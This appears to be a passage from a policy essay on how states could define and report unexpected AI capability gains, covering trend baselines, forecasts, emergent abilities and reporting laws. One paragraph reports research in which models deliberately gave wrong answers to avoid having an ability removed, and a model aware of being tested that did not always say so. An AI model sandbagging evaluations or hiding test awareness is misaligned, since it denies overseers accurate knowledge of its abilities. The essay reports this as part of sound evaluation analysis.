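### Selective warnings and distrust

A state that warns only some of its friends shows the others that it trusts them less. After the spring and summer of 2026, several objected. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set controls rather than have them imposed. Axios concluded that allies would have to get used to being treated as trusted partners only in some cases.

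The German Marshall Fund describes the order as a lesson in dependency that strengthened the case for European alternatives. An ally that builds its own frontier models because it fears being cut off will eventually have findings to share, and it may take the events of June into account when deciding whether to share them.

The damage seems limited so far. The German Marshall Fund says years of joint operations and intelligence sharing kept trust strong between European and American cybersecurity specialists. It wants a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they escalate. Around the time of the June order, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI went further at a G7 summit in France, asking leaders for an American-led coalition with binding safety rules, cooperation on AI risks, and chip controls that exclude adversaries. A standing coalition of this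 kind could agree in advance which members to tell about a finding and how quickly, so that nobody finds out their status only when a model stops working.

Warning only allies would do nothing for countries outside the alliance. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepts that Amodei has understood the scale of the problem, but argues that dangers affecting everyone need institutions that the people at risk have helped to shape. A rival that learns it was deliberately excluded may also assume the worst the next time it hears nothing. If Chinese officials suspect that Washington kept the cryptographic weaknesses quiet to exploit them, they have less reason to report a dangerous Chinese model through the incident channel.

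Amodei says agreements with authoritarian governments are worth attempting but depend on checking that they comply. The need to check is a serious difficulty for a pact to slow AI development, because a state that cheats can gain a decisive advantage, but it matters less for a warning. A state that tells its rival to replace a type of encryption doesn't need to verify anything afterwards, and it loses only what the message reveals. The case for withholding a warning therefore depends on how much it reveals and whether the rival would soon have found out anyway. Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher, doubted that the cryptographic findings could stay secret for long. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters, which also cited estimates that Chinese models were only about 90 days behind.

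## Can an unexpected capability gain be defined in advance?

A rule about unexpected gains works only if somebody has written down what to expect. In the earlier example of the hacking exercises, the new model scored 60 percent, which is a shock compared with the roughly 26 percent that the past trend pointed to. Outside forecasters who had guessed 45 percent would be less surprised. The developer's engineers might not be surprised if they had trained the model with ten times the usual computing power and predicted 58 percent. An agreement between governments to warn each other about any model that solves more than half the exercises would not depend on anyone's expectations.

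An agreement that covers "unexpected" gains therefore has to specify the baseline they are measured against. Each possible baseline relies on data held by different people and can be manipulated in a different way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best test case because several groups have measured how far it departed from what came before. Their estimates range from less than one month to about seven months.

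### The past trend

Anthropic tracks its models with a capability index adapted from one by Epoch AI, a research group. The index combines scores on many tests into one number, using the statistical method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It places models and tests on the same scale, so a model scores higher for passing hard tests, and a test ranks as harder if only strong models pass it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the index is fitted to data from about 300 models and hundreds of tests. A model can be scored without results from every test, but the error bars are wider.

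In its system card for Opus 4.7, a model announced nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a straight line through eight earlier frontier models. The index had risen by about 13.6 points a year, or 1.13 a month. Dividing each model's distance above that line by the monthly rise gives its lead over the trend:

- Mythos Preview stood about 5.8 points above the line, which is 5.1 months ahead.
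- Opus 4.7 stood about 1.0 point above it, which is 0.9 months ahead.

If states agreed to warn each other about any model at least three months ahead of trend, which is 3.4 points on this scale, Mythos Preview would require a warning and Opus 4.7 would not. That seems about right. If the trigger were six months, or 6.8 points, Mythos Preview would fall one point short.

The index isn't precise enough to settle a dispute over one point. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, Mythos Preview scores 158.9, with a 95 percent interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Applied to the April figures, that interval puts the model 2.7 to 8.6 months ahead, a range that includes both triggers and doesn't account for uncertainty in the line itself.

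Scores also move when the model does not change. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 in June and 159.5 in September, after Anthropic updated the set of tests and reran the whole fit. The drop equals 1.6 months of ordinary progress, though other models' scores shift in the same rerun. Gaps between models seem steadier. In May Anthropic used 11 tests instead of the usual 25, and Mythos Preview scored 4.2 points higher than Opus 4.7, compared with roughly 4.5 in the April figures.

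Anthropic holds most of this data, and most of the tests are internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores. A company could avoid the trigger without falsifying anything, either by leaving out the tests on which the new model did best or by releasing a few intermediate models so that the line bends upwards before it releases the strongest one. Independent evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but based this judgement mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic.

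The result also depends on which date is used. Anthropic first made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If a model with the same score were dated from then, it would be about 6.5 months ahead and would pass the six-month trigger. This probably overstates the lead, since the early version was weaker than the final one. But a warning is meant to arrive early, so it would be odd for a rule to start counting at the public announcement.

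### Other measurements of the same model

Anthropic also measured the jump as a change in speed. It split the trend in two, fitted a line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5 and about 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6. With the later break, the second line runs through just two models released two months apart, so one good result makes it very steep. Under a rule that required a warning when progress "triples", the analyst's choice of break would determine whether a warning was due.

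Other analyses measured hacking ability on its own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months). It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). A blog analysis from May, *How good is Mythos?*, pooled the hacking tests then available and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead. It also estimated that Mythos Preview led the best models from all companies by one to two months in general ability.

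| Measurement | Months ahead of trend | Three-month trigger | Six-month trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index | 5.1 | Warn | Don't warn |
| The same, dated from first internal use | 6.5 | Warn | Warn |
| Mythos Preview, hacking, Epoch AI | 7 | Warn | Warn |
| Mythos Preview, hacking, *How good is Mythos?* | 0.75 | Don't warn | Don't warn |
| Mythos Preview, general ability, *How good is Mythos?* | 1 to 2 | Don't warn | Don't warn |
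| Opus 4.7, Anthropic's index | 0.9 | Don't warn | Don't warn |

The two hacking estimates differ partly because of timing. By June, Epoch AI could include new and harder tests, on which Mythos Preview scored well above GPT-5.5. Some of the earlier comparisons had also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. In May, no model was known to have completed Cooling Tower, the harder of two simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses for testing. The institute later reported that the finished Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts.

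The analysts also disagree about a test called CyberGym, in which models reproduce known software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 82. *How good is Mythos?* treats this as the best evidence against a big jump. Epoch AI suspects that models are close to the highest score achievable on the test, in which case two models of quite different ability could get the same score.

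Epoch AI's later estimate is probably the better one for writing working attacks, since it rests on tests where higher scores were still possible. It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 262 percent above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models given the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. An agreement would therefore have to specify the ability as well as the baseline. It would also have to allow for delays in evidence, since the best evidence on Mythos Preview came two months after the announcement, when a warning would have been late.

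### Whose trend, and when does it reset?

Much of the gap between 5.1 months and one or two months arises because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, while the blog analysis compared it with models from all developers. On the US mathematical olympiad problems for 2026, Mythos Preview scored 97.6 percent, far above any earlier Claude model but only slightly above the 95 percent that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached in March.

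Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* argues that it is correct to compare Claude models with each other, and attributes the model's lead to its extra size. That comparison may be the right way to learn what Anthropic did differently, but the industry's trend is more useful for deciding when to warn other states. If a weak developer caught up with the leaders in one step, it would break sharply from its own trend, but the world would already know about the capability.

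The rule also needs to cover what happens after a jump. Anthropic found in June that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. By September, it had concluded that the Mythos Preview jump was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". If the old line stays in place, every later model on the raised trend triggers another warning, even without a new jump. If the line resets after each model, progress could speed up for years without any release departing far from the one before.

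Recent scores show how much the choice of baseline matters. On 4 December, Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic had given an unreleased internal model a score of 186.3, against 179.4 for the best public model, Fable 5.2. In September the company's top published score was 162. At 13.6 points a year, going from 162 to 179 would take about 15 months. Some of the rise may come from a rescaling of the index. A reader who replied to Lifland called the internal model "on-trend" because it matched the pace of Anthropic's previous two Opus releases, but by the spring's baseline it would be a very large surprise.

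### Outside forecasts

Public forecasts avoid some of these problems, because developers don't control them and nobody can adjust them after seeing the result. But if the forecasts are usually too low, nearly every model will count as a surprise.

Forecasts of AI progress have usually been too low. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still guessed too low. Todd himself expected faster progress than most, yet he predicted that models would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

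Earlier forecasts also underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for a test of competition mathematics called MATH. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13 percent by June 2022, but the best score was 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI did so in July 2025.

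If a foreign ministry received a notice each time a model beat the median forecast, it would soon stop reading the notices. Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic by Todd's count, so if their forecasts were the baseline, hardly any gain would count as unexpected. A government that wanted to stay silent could therefore choose optimistic forecasters.

One fix is to adjust the trigger for the forecasters' average error. If models had beaten a panel's forecasts by four months on average, a trigger set at three months ahead of forecast would move to seven. Another is to ask forecasters for a range and require a warning only when a result exceeds the level they gave a 5 percent chance of being reached. But that only filters out ordinary progress if the ranges are wide enough, and forecasters who miss by 62 points probably need much wider ones. Public forecasts also tend to cover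 public tests. Few outsiders could forecast the results of a company's secret test of whether a model can help with pathogens, because they don't know the past scores.

### The developer's own prediction

A developer should be harder to surprise than anyone else, because it knows how much computing power it is using, which new methods it has tried and how the model is performing partway through training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's success on some programming problems from much smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It also describes a task on which small models did worse as they got larger, a trend that GPT-4 reversed.

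Mythos Preview may not have completely surprised Anthropic. The company says early signs during training suggested very strong general abilities, so it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use the model widely. It attributes the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers, but keeps the details secret. A company that knew about those advances could have predicted a score well above the trend. A model can therefore be several months ahead of the trend and still be roughly what its developer expected.

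Defining an unexpected gain by the developer's forecast alone has a serious flaw. Other states have as much reason to want a warning about a large jump that the developer foresaw as about one it didn't. The forecast is also easy to manipulate, because a company that wants to avoid reporting can predict a huge gain every time.

Sealed predictions would make it harder for developers to inflate their forecasts so that no gain counts as unexpected. Before a training run, the developer could lodge a range of expected scores with a public body such as the AI Security Institute, which would open it after testing. If a company always predicted huge gains, its record would soon show that its forecasts were too high. The institute could then discount the company's forecasts or ask for an explanation. But a frontier developer may train only a few major models a year, so it could take several years to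 distinguish deliberate inflation from bad luck.

### A named threshold

The last baseline, a capability threshold, doesn't depend on what anyone expected. The developer usually holds the test results, but a state could run its own tests against the same threshold. The wording of the threshold and the choice of test become open to manipulation instead.

Even a threshold written in advance can leave a lot to judgement. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company wrote in September that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model does. It protects its strongest models as if they had crossed the threshold. That's sensible for safety, but it leaves open whether a government bound to report crossings would have to warn other states.

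Anthropic's old test suite could no longer show that Mythos Preview was below the company's threshold for automated AI research, because the model beat the best human results on all but one of the tasks. Anthropic instead asked 18 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. The official responsible for the policy then judged, mainly from how staff were using the model, that it was not close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic called this an informed decision but said its basis was hard to make clear to outsiders, and a rival government would have no way to check it. The company was also less confident in the decision than it had been for any earlier model.

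### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden gains are real or come from how testers score the results. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic and language tasks, models scored near chance over a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at larger sizes.

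Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. If its accuracy on each step rises from 70 to 80 to 90 to 99 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 3 to 11 to 35 to 90 percent. Steady improvement on each step therefore produces a sharp rise in the overall score. When the researchers gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps disappeared.

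Later work supports parts of both views. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models' task performance with their error in predicting text, which falls fairly smoothly during training. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until that error dropped below a certain level, even under measures that gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that extra training on a task could bring out an ability in smaller models first. In some cases, this made it possible to predict the ability's appearance in models trained with up to four times the computing power.

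A warning system has reason to track both partial and complete success. Partial credit can show that a model is approaching an ability it does not yet have. On the easier of the British institute's two simulated networks, an attack takes 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 28 of them in its best attempt. Mythos Preview then completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, which someone counting steps could have expected. But most of the damage from such an attack comes at the end, so the jump from no complete attacks to several matters to the network's owner even if the number of completed steps rose smoothly.

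### Abilities that testers miss

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues raised one OpenAI model's score on arithmetic questions from about 18 to 79 percent by adding the words "Let's think step by step", without changing the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews many such improvements, including better prompts and access to tools. Most of those examined improved results on some test by as much as training with five times more computing power would have.

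Recent models show the same effect. Anthropic has a task in which a model speeds up code, and treats a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard software around it and 427-fold with an experimental version of that software. Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold with the standard software. An engineer who improved the software could therefore have produced a bigger gain than a new generation of model did. If that happened a year after a model's release, the trigger might apply to a model that anyone can use, and the government might never hear of the gain.

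Tests also stop measuring gains once they become too easy for a model. Most of the tests in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which is why its error bars are so wide. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and, as Anthropic reports, still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but even honest testers can miss a jump when the tests are too easy.

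Ordinary mistakes add to the uncertainty. In June, Anthropic discovered that one of its research tests had run on whichever type of processor was free. When it repeated the test with the hardware held constant, one model's score rose by 59 percent and another's did not rise.

A model that suspects it is being tested could also hide an ability. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a 2024 paper by Meinke and colleagues at the safety laboratory Apollo Research, describes how some models deliberately gave wrong answers in arithmetic tests after reading that scoring too well would lead their developers to remove the ability. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was aware of being tested at significant rates and did not always say so. Such awareness doesn't prove that a model is holding back, and refusal is probably the more common cause of low scores. For that reason, Anthropic runs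 many biology tests on versions without the usual safeguards, though even those versions occasionally refuse. But if a score is low because the model withheld effort, a later accurate score will look like a sudden gain even though the model had the ability all along.

### How the health regulations handle the unexpected

States already have a duty to report unexpected events in one field. The *International Health Regulations* (2005), which bind almost every country, require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about certain outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. Annex 2 is a flow chart that helps officials decide which outbreaks qualify, and it has three ways in:

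- A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza always requires notification.
- For a second list, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always work through four questions.
- They must also do so for any other event that might concern other countries, including one with an unknown cause.

The questions are whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is "unusual or unexpected", whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. A yes to any two of these questions requires notification.

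The annex also gives examples of what makes an event unusual, such as an unknown agent, cases more severe than expected, or an outbreak outside the usual season or place. Unexpected events include the return of a disease that the country had eliminated. For the four diseases on the first list, the regulations classify any case in advance as unusual or unexpected, so officials don't need a baseline.

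This design would suit AI better than a trigger based on surprise alone. States could agree on a short list of abilities that always require a warning, such as breaking into several well-defended practice networks without human help. For any other ability, officials would ask whether it could cause severe harm, whether it was unexpected, whether others might soon have it, and whether foreign systems were exposed. Mythos Preview would probably get a yes on the first, third and fourth questions. The developer's government would then have to warn other states, even if analysts still disagreed about whether the model was one month ahead of trend or seven. An unexplained jump in chess ability would get only one yes, so it would not require a warning.

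Some of the annex's weaknesses would carry over too. Words like "serious" and "significant" leave a reluctant government room to avoid reporting. A list of dangerous abilities will also go out of date faster than a list of diseases, so it would need frequent revision.

Other parts of the health system have no AI equivalent. Health ministries have counted cases for decades, so they know roughly how much influenza to expect in January, whereas Anthropic's trend rested on eight models and a set of tests that keeps changing. Doctors in other countries can often spot an outbreak without help from the government concerned. WHO can act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them. It did so on 1 January 2020, after its office in China noticed a public statement about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and Chinese officials replied two days later. No body has the power to request such verification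 about an unreleased AI model.

### What evidence would settle it?

The most useful experiment would take few resources. Three teams working independently could apply the same written rule to every frontier model since 2024, using only the scores available at each model's release. If they flagged nearly the same models, the definition would be good enough for a treaty. Anthropic has done something similar for its own index, refitting it at each past release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. But a company checking its own models with mostly private tests can't show that rival governments would agree, so the teams would need to include people from both the United States and China.

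Sealed forecasts would show whether developers can predict their own models' capabilities. After perhaps 20 forecasts, it should be clear whether results fall inside the stated ranges about as often as the developers expected. If they do, a result far outside its range could reasonably be called unexpected.

Testers could also retest models a year after release, using the best tools then available, to measure how much ability they had missed. If the missed ability usually amounted to less than a month of progress, a three-month trigger could work. If it often amounted to six months, as the results for Opus 4.6 suggest is possible, the trigger would reflect the testers' skill more than the model's ability, and states would do better to rely on a list of named abilities.

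## Would the developer's own government know in time?

Governments could agree on a list of abilities that always require a warning and still send very few warnings, because private companies hold most of the evidence. To send a useful warning, a government has to learn of an ability before the news is public. The America First Policy Institute, in *Under the Radar*, estimated that in early 2026 the best models inside top companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones. A foreign government could often read about a new ability in a system card after about two months, so that is a reasonable limit for a useful warning. The gap varies, however. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

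### From the test team to another state

Suppose that on 1 March, testers at an American company find that a half-trained model can take over the software that controls a power grid. Before an official in another country hears about it from Washington, the finding has to pass through five stages:

1. The testers convince the company's leaders that the result is real. They may need to repeat the test, and the leaders may decide that the model falls just short of the threshold.
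2. The company tells a federal agency. No federal law requires this, and several agencies could be the right one.
3. The agency checks the result, either by testing the model itself or by going through the company's evidence.
4. The agency passes the finding to the State Department or the White House. If the finding is classified, it may stop here. It may also stop if an intelligence agency wants to use the ability.
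5. Diplomats decide whom to tell, write a message that doesn't give away the method, and send it.

If each stage takes two weeks, the message goes out on 10 May, when the company may already have released the model. If each takes three days, the message goes out on 16 March. OpenAI got through the first stage overnight with Astra, but took 54 days to notice that one of its agents had entered Australia's Medicare portal. Reporting laws mostly affect the second stage.

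### What companies have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the main American law on the subject. It requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

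The law lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require harm. Even the theft of a model's parameters counts only if it results in death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The power grid finding fits none of the four. Gomez and colleagues' criticism of rules that apply only after harm is confirmed holds for most of this list.

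Another clause in SB 53 comes closer to covering capability findings. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. If the company in the example had assessed what its grid-hacking model could do while employees were using it, the finding should appear in the summary. But a finding made the day after one summary might not reach the office until the next, three months later. For findings made at random times, the average delay would be about six weeks, which is most of the two months.

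These summaries may also stay within the office that receives them. SB 53 lets the office and the state's attorney general pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. That clause doesn't cover the internal-use summaries, which the office has to restrict to staff with a specific need to know. The law therefore doesn't expressly allow the office to send the federal government the document most likely to contain an early finding, and it doesn't mention foreign governments.

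Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents could also alert the government. SB 53 forbids developers to punish them for telling a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. This might protect an employee who reported the grid finding because they thought the company was withholding it, although a company that had cut off access to the model could argue that the model posed no such danger.

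The other main reporting rules differ a lot in speed and much less in what triggers them.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Must harm have occurred? | Sharing with other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Yes, except for some deception by a model | Not mentioned |
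| SB 53, internal use | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same office | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | No | Not mentioned |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Mostly | No express route |
| EU AI Act, large models | Training has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ calculations | European Commission | Two weeks | No | Allowed under confidentiality arrangements |
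| EU AI Act and code of practice, incidents | Serious incident | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, except for serious security breaches | Allowed under confidentiality arrangements |
| EU code of practice, forecasts | Developer adopts or updates its safety framework | EU AI Office | Five business days | No | Allowed under confidentiality arrangements |
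| China, cybersecurity incidents | Serious network incident | Internet regulator, police or sector regulator | One to four hours | Yes | Left to the government |
| China, software flaws | Flaw in a company's own product | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Two days | No | Companies and researchers may tell only the product's maker |
| China, national emergency plan | AI safety incident, among many other emergencies | Local governments, then higher levels | None specific to AI | An incident, or signs of one | Left to the government |

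New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. But lawmakers amended it to follow California's definitions closely, so a test result alone is unlikely to require a report in New York either.

### Forecasts filed in Brussels

The European Union's AI Act applies to leading American developers when they put a model on the European market, so the EU can receive information about their models that no US federal law requires them to give their own government.

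Some of this information arrives early, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ calculations. The notice shows how much computing power the training uses but little about what the model can do.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, each developer divides a risk such as cyberattacks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. It forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explains its assumptions. The developer sends this forecast to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, as part of its safety framework.

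This gives a public authority something close to the sealed predictions that would help define what counts as a surprise. If a developer wrote in January that it expected to reach the next tier between September and December, but its model got there in March, the AI Office could see that the model had improved much faster than the developer expected.

The forecasts have weaknesses, though. Companies write their own tiers and can give wide ranges, and an estimate can be up to a year old. More importantly, the AI Office needs the result as well as the forecast. It normally gets the result in a report due when the model goes on sale, or sometimes up to 15 business days later. A company that keeps a model for its own research has to report much less to the AI Office.

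Once the Commission has a finding, it is better placed to share it than California is. The AI Act lets it exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. None of the other laws in the table seems to expressly permit this. However, the Act does not require the Commission to share, and the Commission would need an arrangement with Beijing or Washington before it could exchange confidential information with either.

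### Chinese rules

China has the shortest deadlines in the table. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other companies have had four. But these rules still apply only after an incident has happened. The national emergency plan, which the government revised in early 2025, requires officials to prepare for AI safety incidents, but it doesn't appear to require developers to hand over test results.

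Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must also pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. The assessments focus on prohibited content, and the rules exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally. Officials may well learn more through informal ties with developers, but there is little public evidence of how much.

The rule on software flaws, in force since 2021, bars Chinese companies and researchers from sharing a flaw with any foreign organisation except the product's maker before the flaw is public. If a Chinese model found a flaw in American grid equipment, its developer could tell the manufacturer but not the US government. The rule doesn't bind the Chinese government, so a warning from it would be the only legal way for Washington to hear about the flaw directly from China before publication.

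### What Washington learns

The federal government used to have a formal right to some of this information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies that trained the largest models to share their safety test results. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, notes that President Trump rescinded it within hours of taking office in January 2025. The order was weak even while it was in force. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, pointed out that it relied on a power the government had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. They also doubted that the Commerce Department bureau collecting the reports could share them widely enough with other agencies.

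Agreements with companies have partly replaced the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024 with the body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* adds that the three new companies agreed to provide versions with few or no safeguards, which makes the tests more informative. A task force with staff from several departments runs the tests, which focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

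Foreign governments could once learn something from the test findings that CAISI published. But in June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing them. If those reports are right, the US government now shares less of what it learns with other countries through publication.

Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), followed on 2 June. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. But as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, a company that declines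 to hand over its model can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and might never learn the result.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, sees a large gap in this arrangement. The 30 days count back from a planned release, so the period may never begin for a company that keeps its best model for its own staff. The order also lets developers ask whether a model "under development" is covered, but it is unclear whether asking gives the government access at that stage. Safe Superintelligence, a developer founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the institute says the government has no view into the company. The company probably also falls below California's revenue threshold.

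The institute proposes three ways to close the gap. The government could extend the voluntary framework to internal models, require access as soon as a model matches or beats the company's best on the classified test, or have companies report regularly on their internal models, perhaps monthly. Monthly reports would cut the average wait from six weeks to two. The institute wants to keep such models away from China, so none of its proposals would have Washington warn Beijing, but any of them would give Washington more information that it could use in a warning.

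### A classified threshold

Even a well-informed US government would find it awkward to tell anyone that a model had crossed this threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified and that officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate". The wider framework is also unpublished, so American allies have to guess how it works, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cited people briefed on the framework who said that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities, but that nobody had clearly defined "state of the art".

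If the United States told France that an American model had become a covered frontier model, French officials would not know what the model could do. To explain, the United States would have to reveal part of a classified benchmark or describe the ability in other terms. Describing the ability seems better, and it would be easier if the two governments had already agreed on an unclassified threshold.

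It has also been unclear which agency a company should tell about a finding. Before the June order, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. The order gave the NSA the lead on hacking. It did not create a similar process for biology, so a company with an alarming result about pathogens would probably go to CAISI. A finding about automated AI research has no obvious recipient under either the order or CAISI's stated priorities.

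### What the NSA seems to have known

In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that he did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model.

Several developers now appear to have let the NSA look closely at their models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

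His account also includes the best recent example of a home government hearing about an unexpected gain. In private conversations that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

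These companies told the government about a capability jump before any harm occurred, though no law required them to. The government then kept the news from the public until December, and only Britain is known to have received a private warning. The longest known delay in this case came after Washington had the information, so better reporting laws would have done little to shorten it.

This is one case, and VandeHei does not name his sources. The companies also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate after the June export order. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order threatens every developer and makes the framework voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Such pressure might persuade companies to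 share findings early, but it might also discourage them from testing thoroughly, because an alarming result could lose them a release.

### Coordinated disclosure

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a system that depends less on such pressure. They interviewed 66 experts from governments, companies, universities and think tanks, and based their proposal on the way security researchers handle software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker in private and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it. The proposal would treat a dangerous AI ability in a similar way, with three roles:

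- Finders discover the ability. They might work for the developer, an outside evaluator, a government institute or a university.
- A coordinator, ideally a government office that Congress has assigned to the job, receives their reports and sorts them by urgency.
- Defenders act on the reports. They include agencies responsible for particular risks, AI developers and companies such as DNA suppliers.

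In one of their examples, a developer discovers partway through training that a model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who alerts the national cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result and reports it to the White House's National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Over the following months, agencies use the model to find and fix flaws. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model and attacks with it, but achieves very little.

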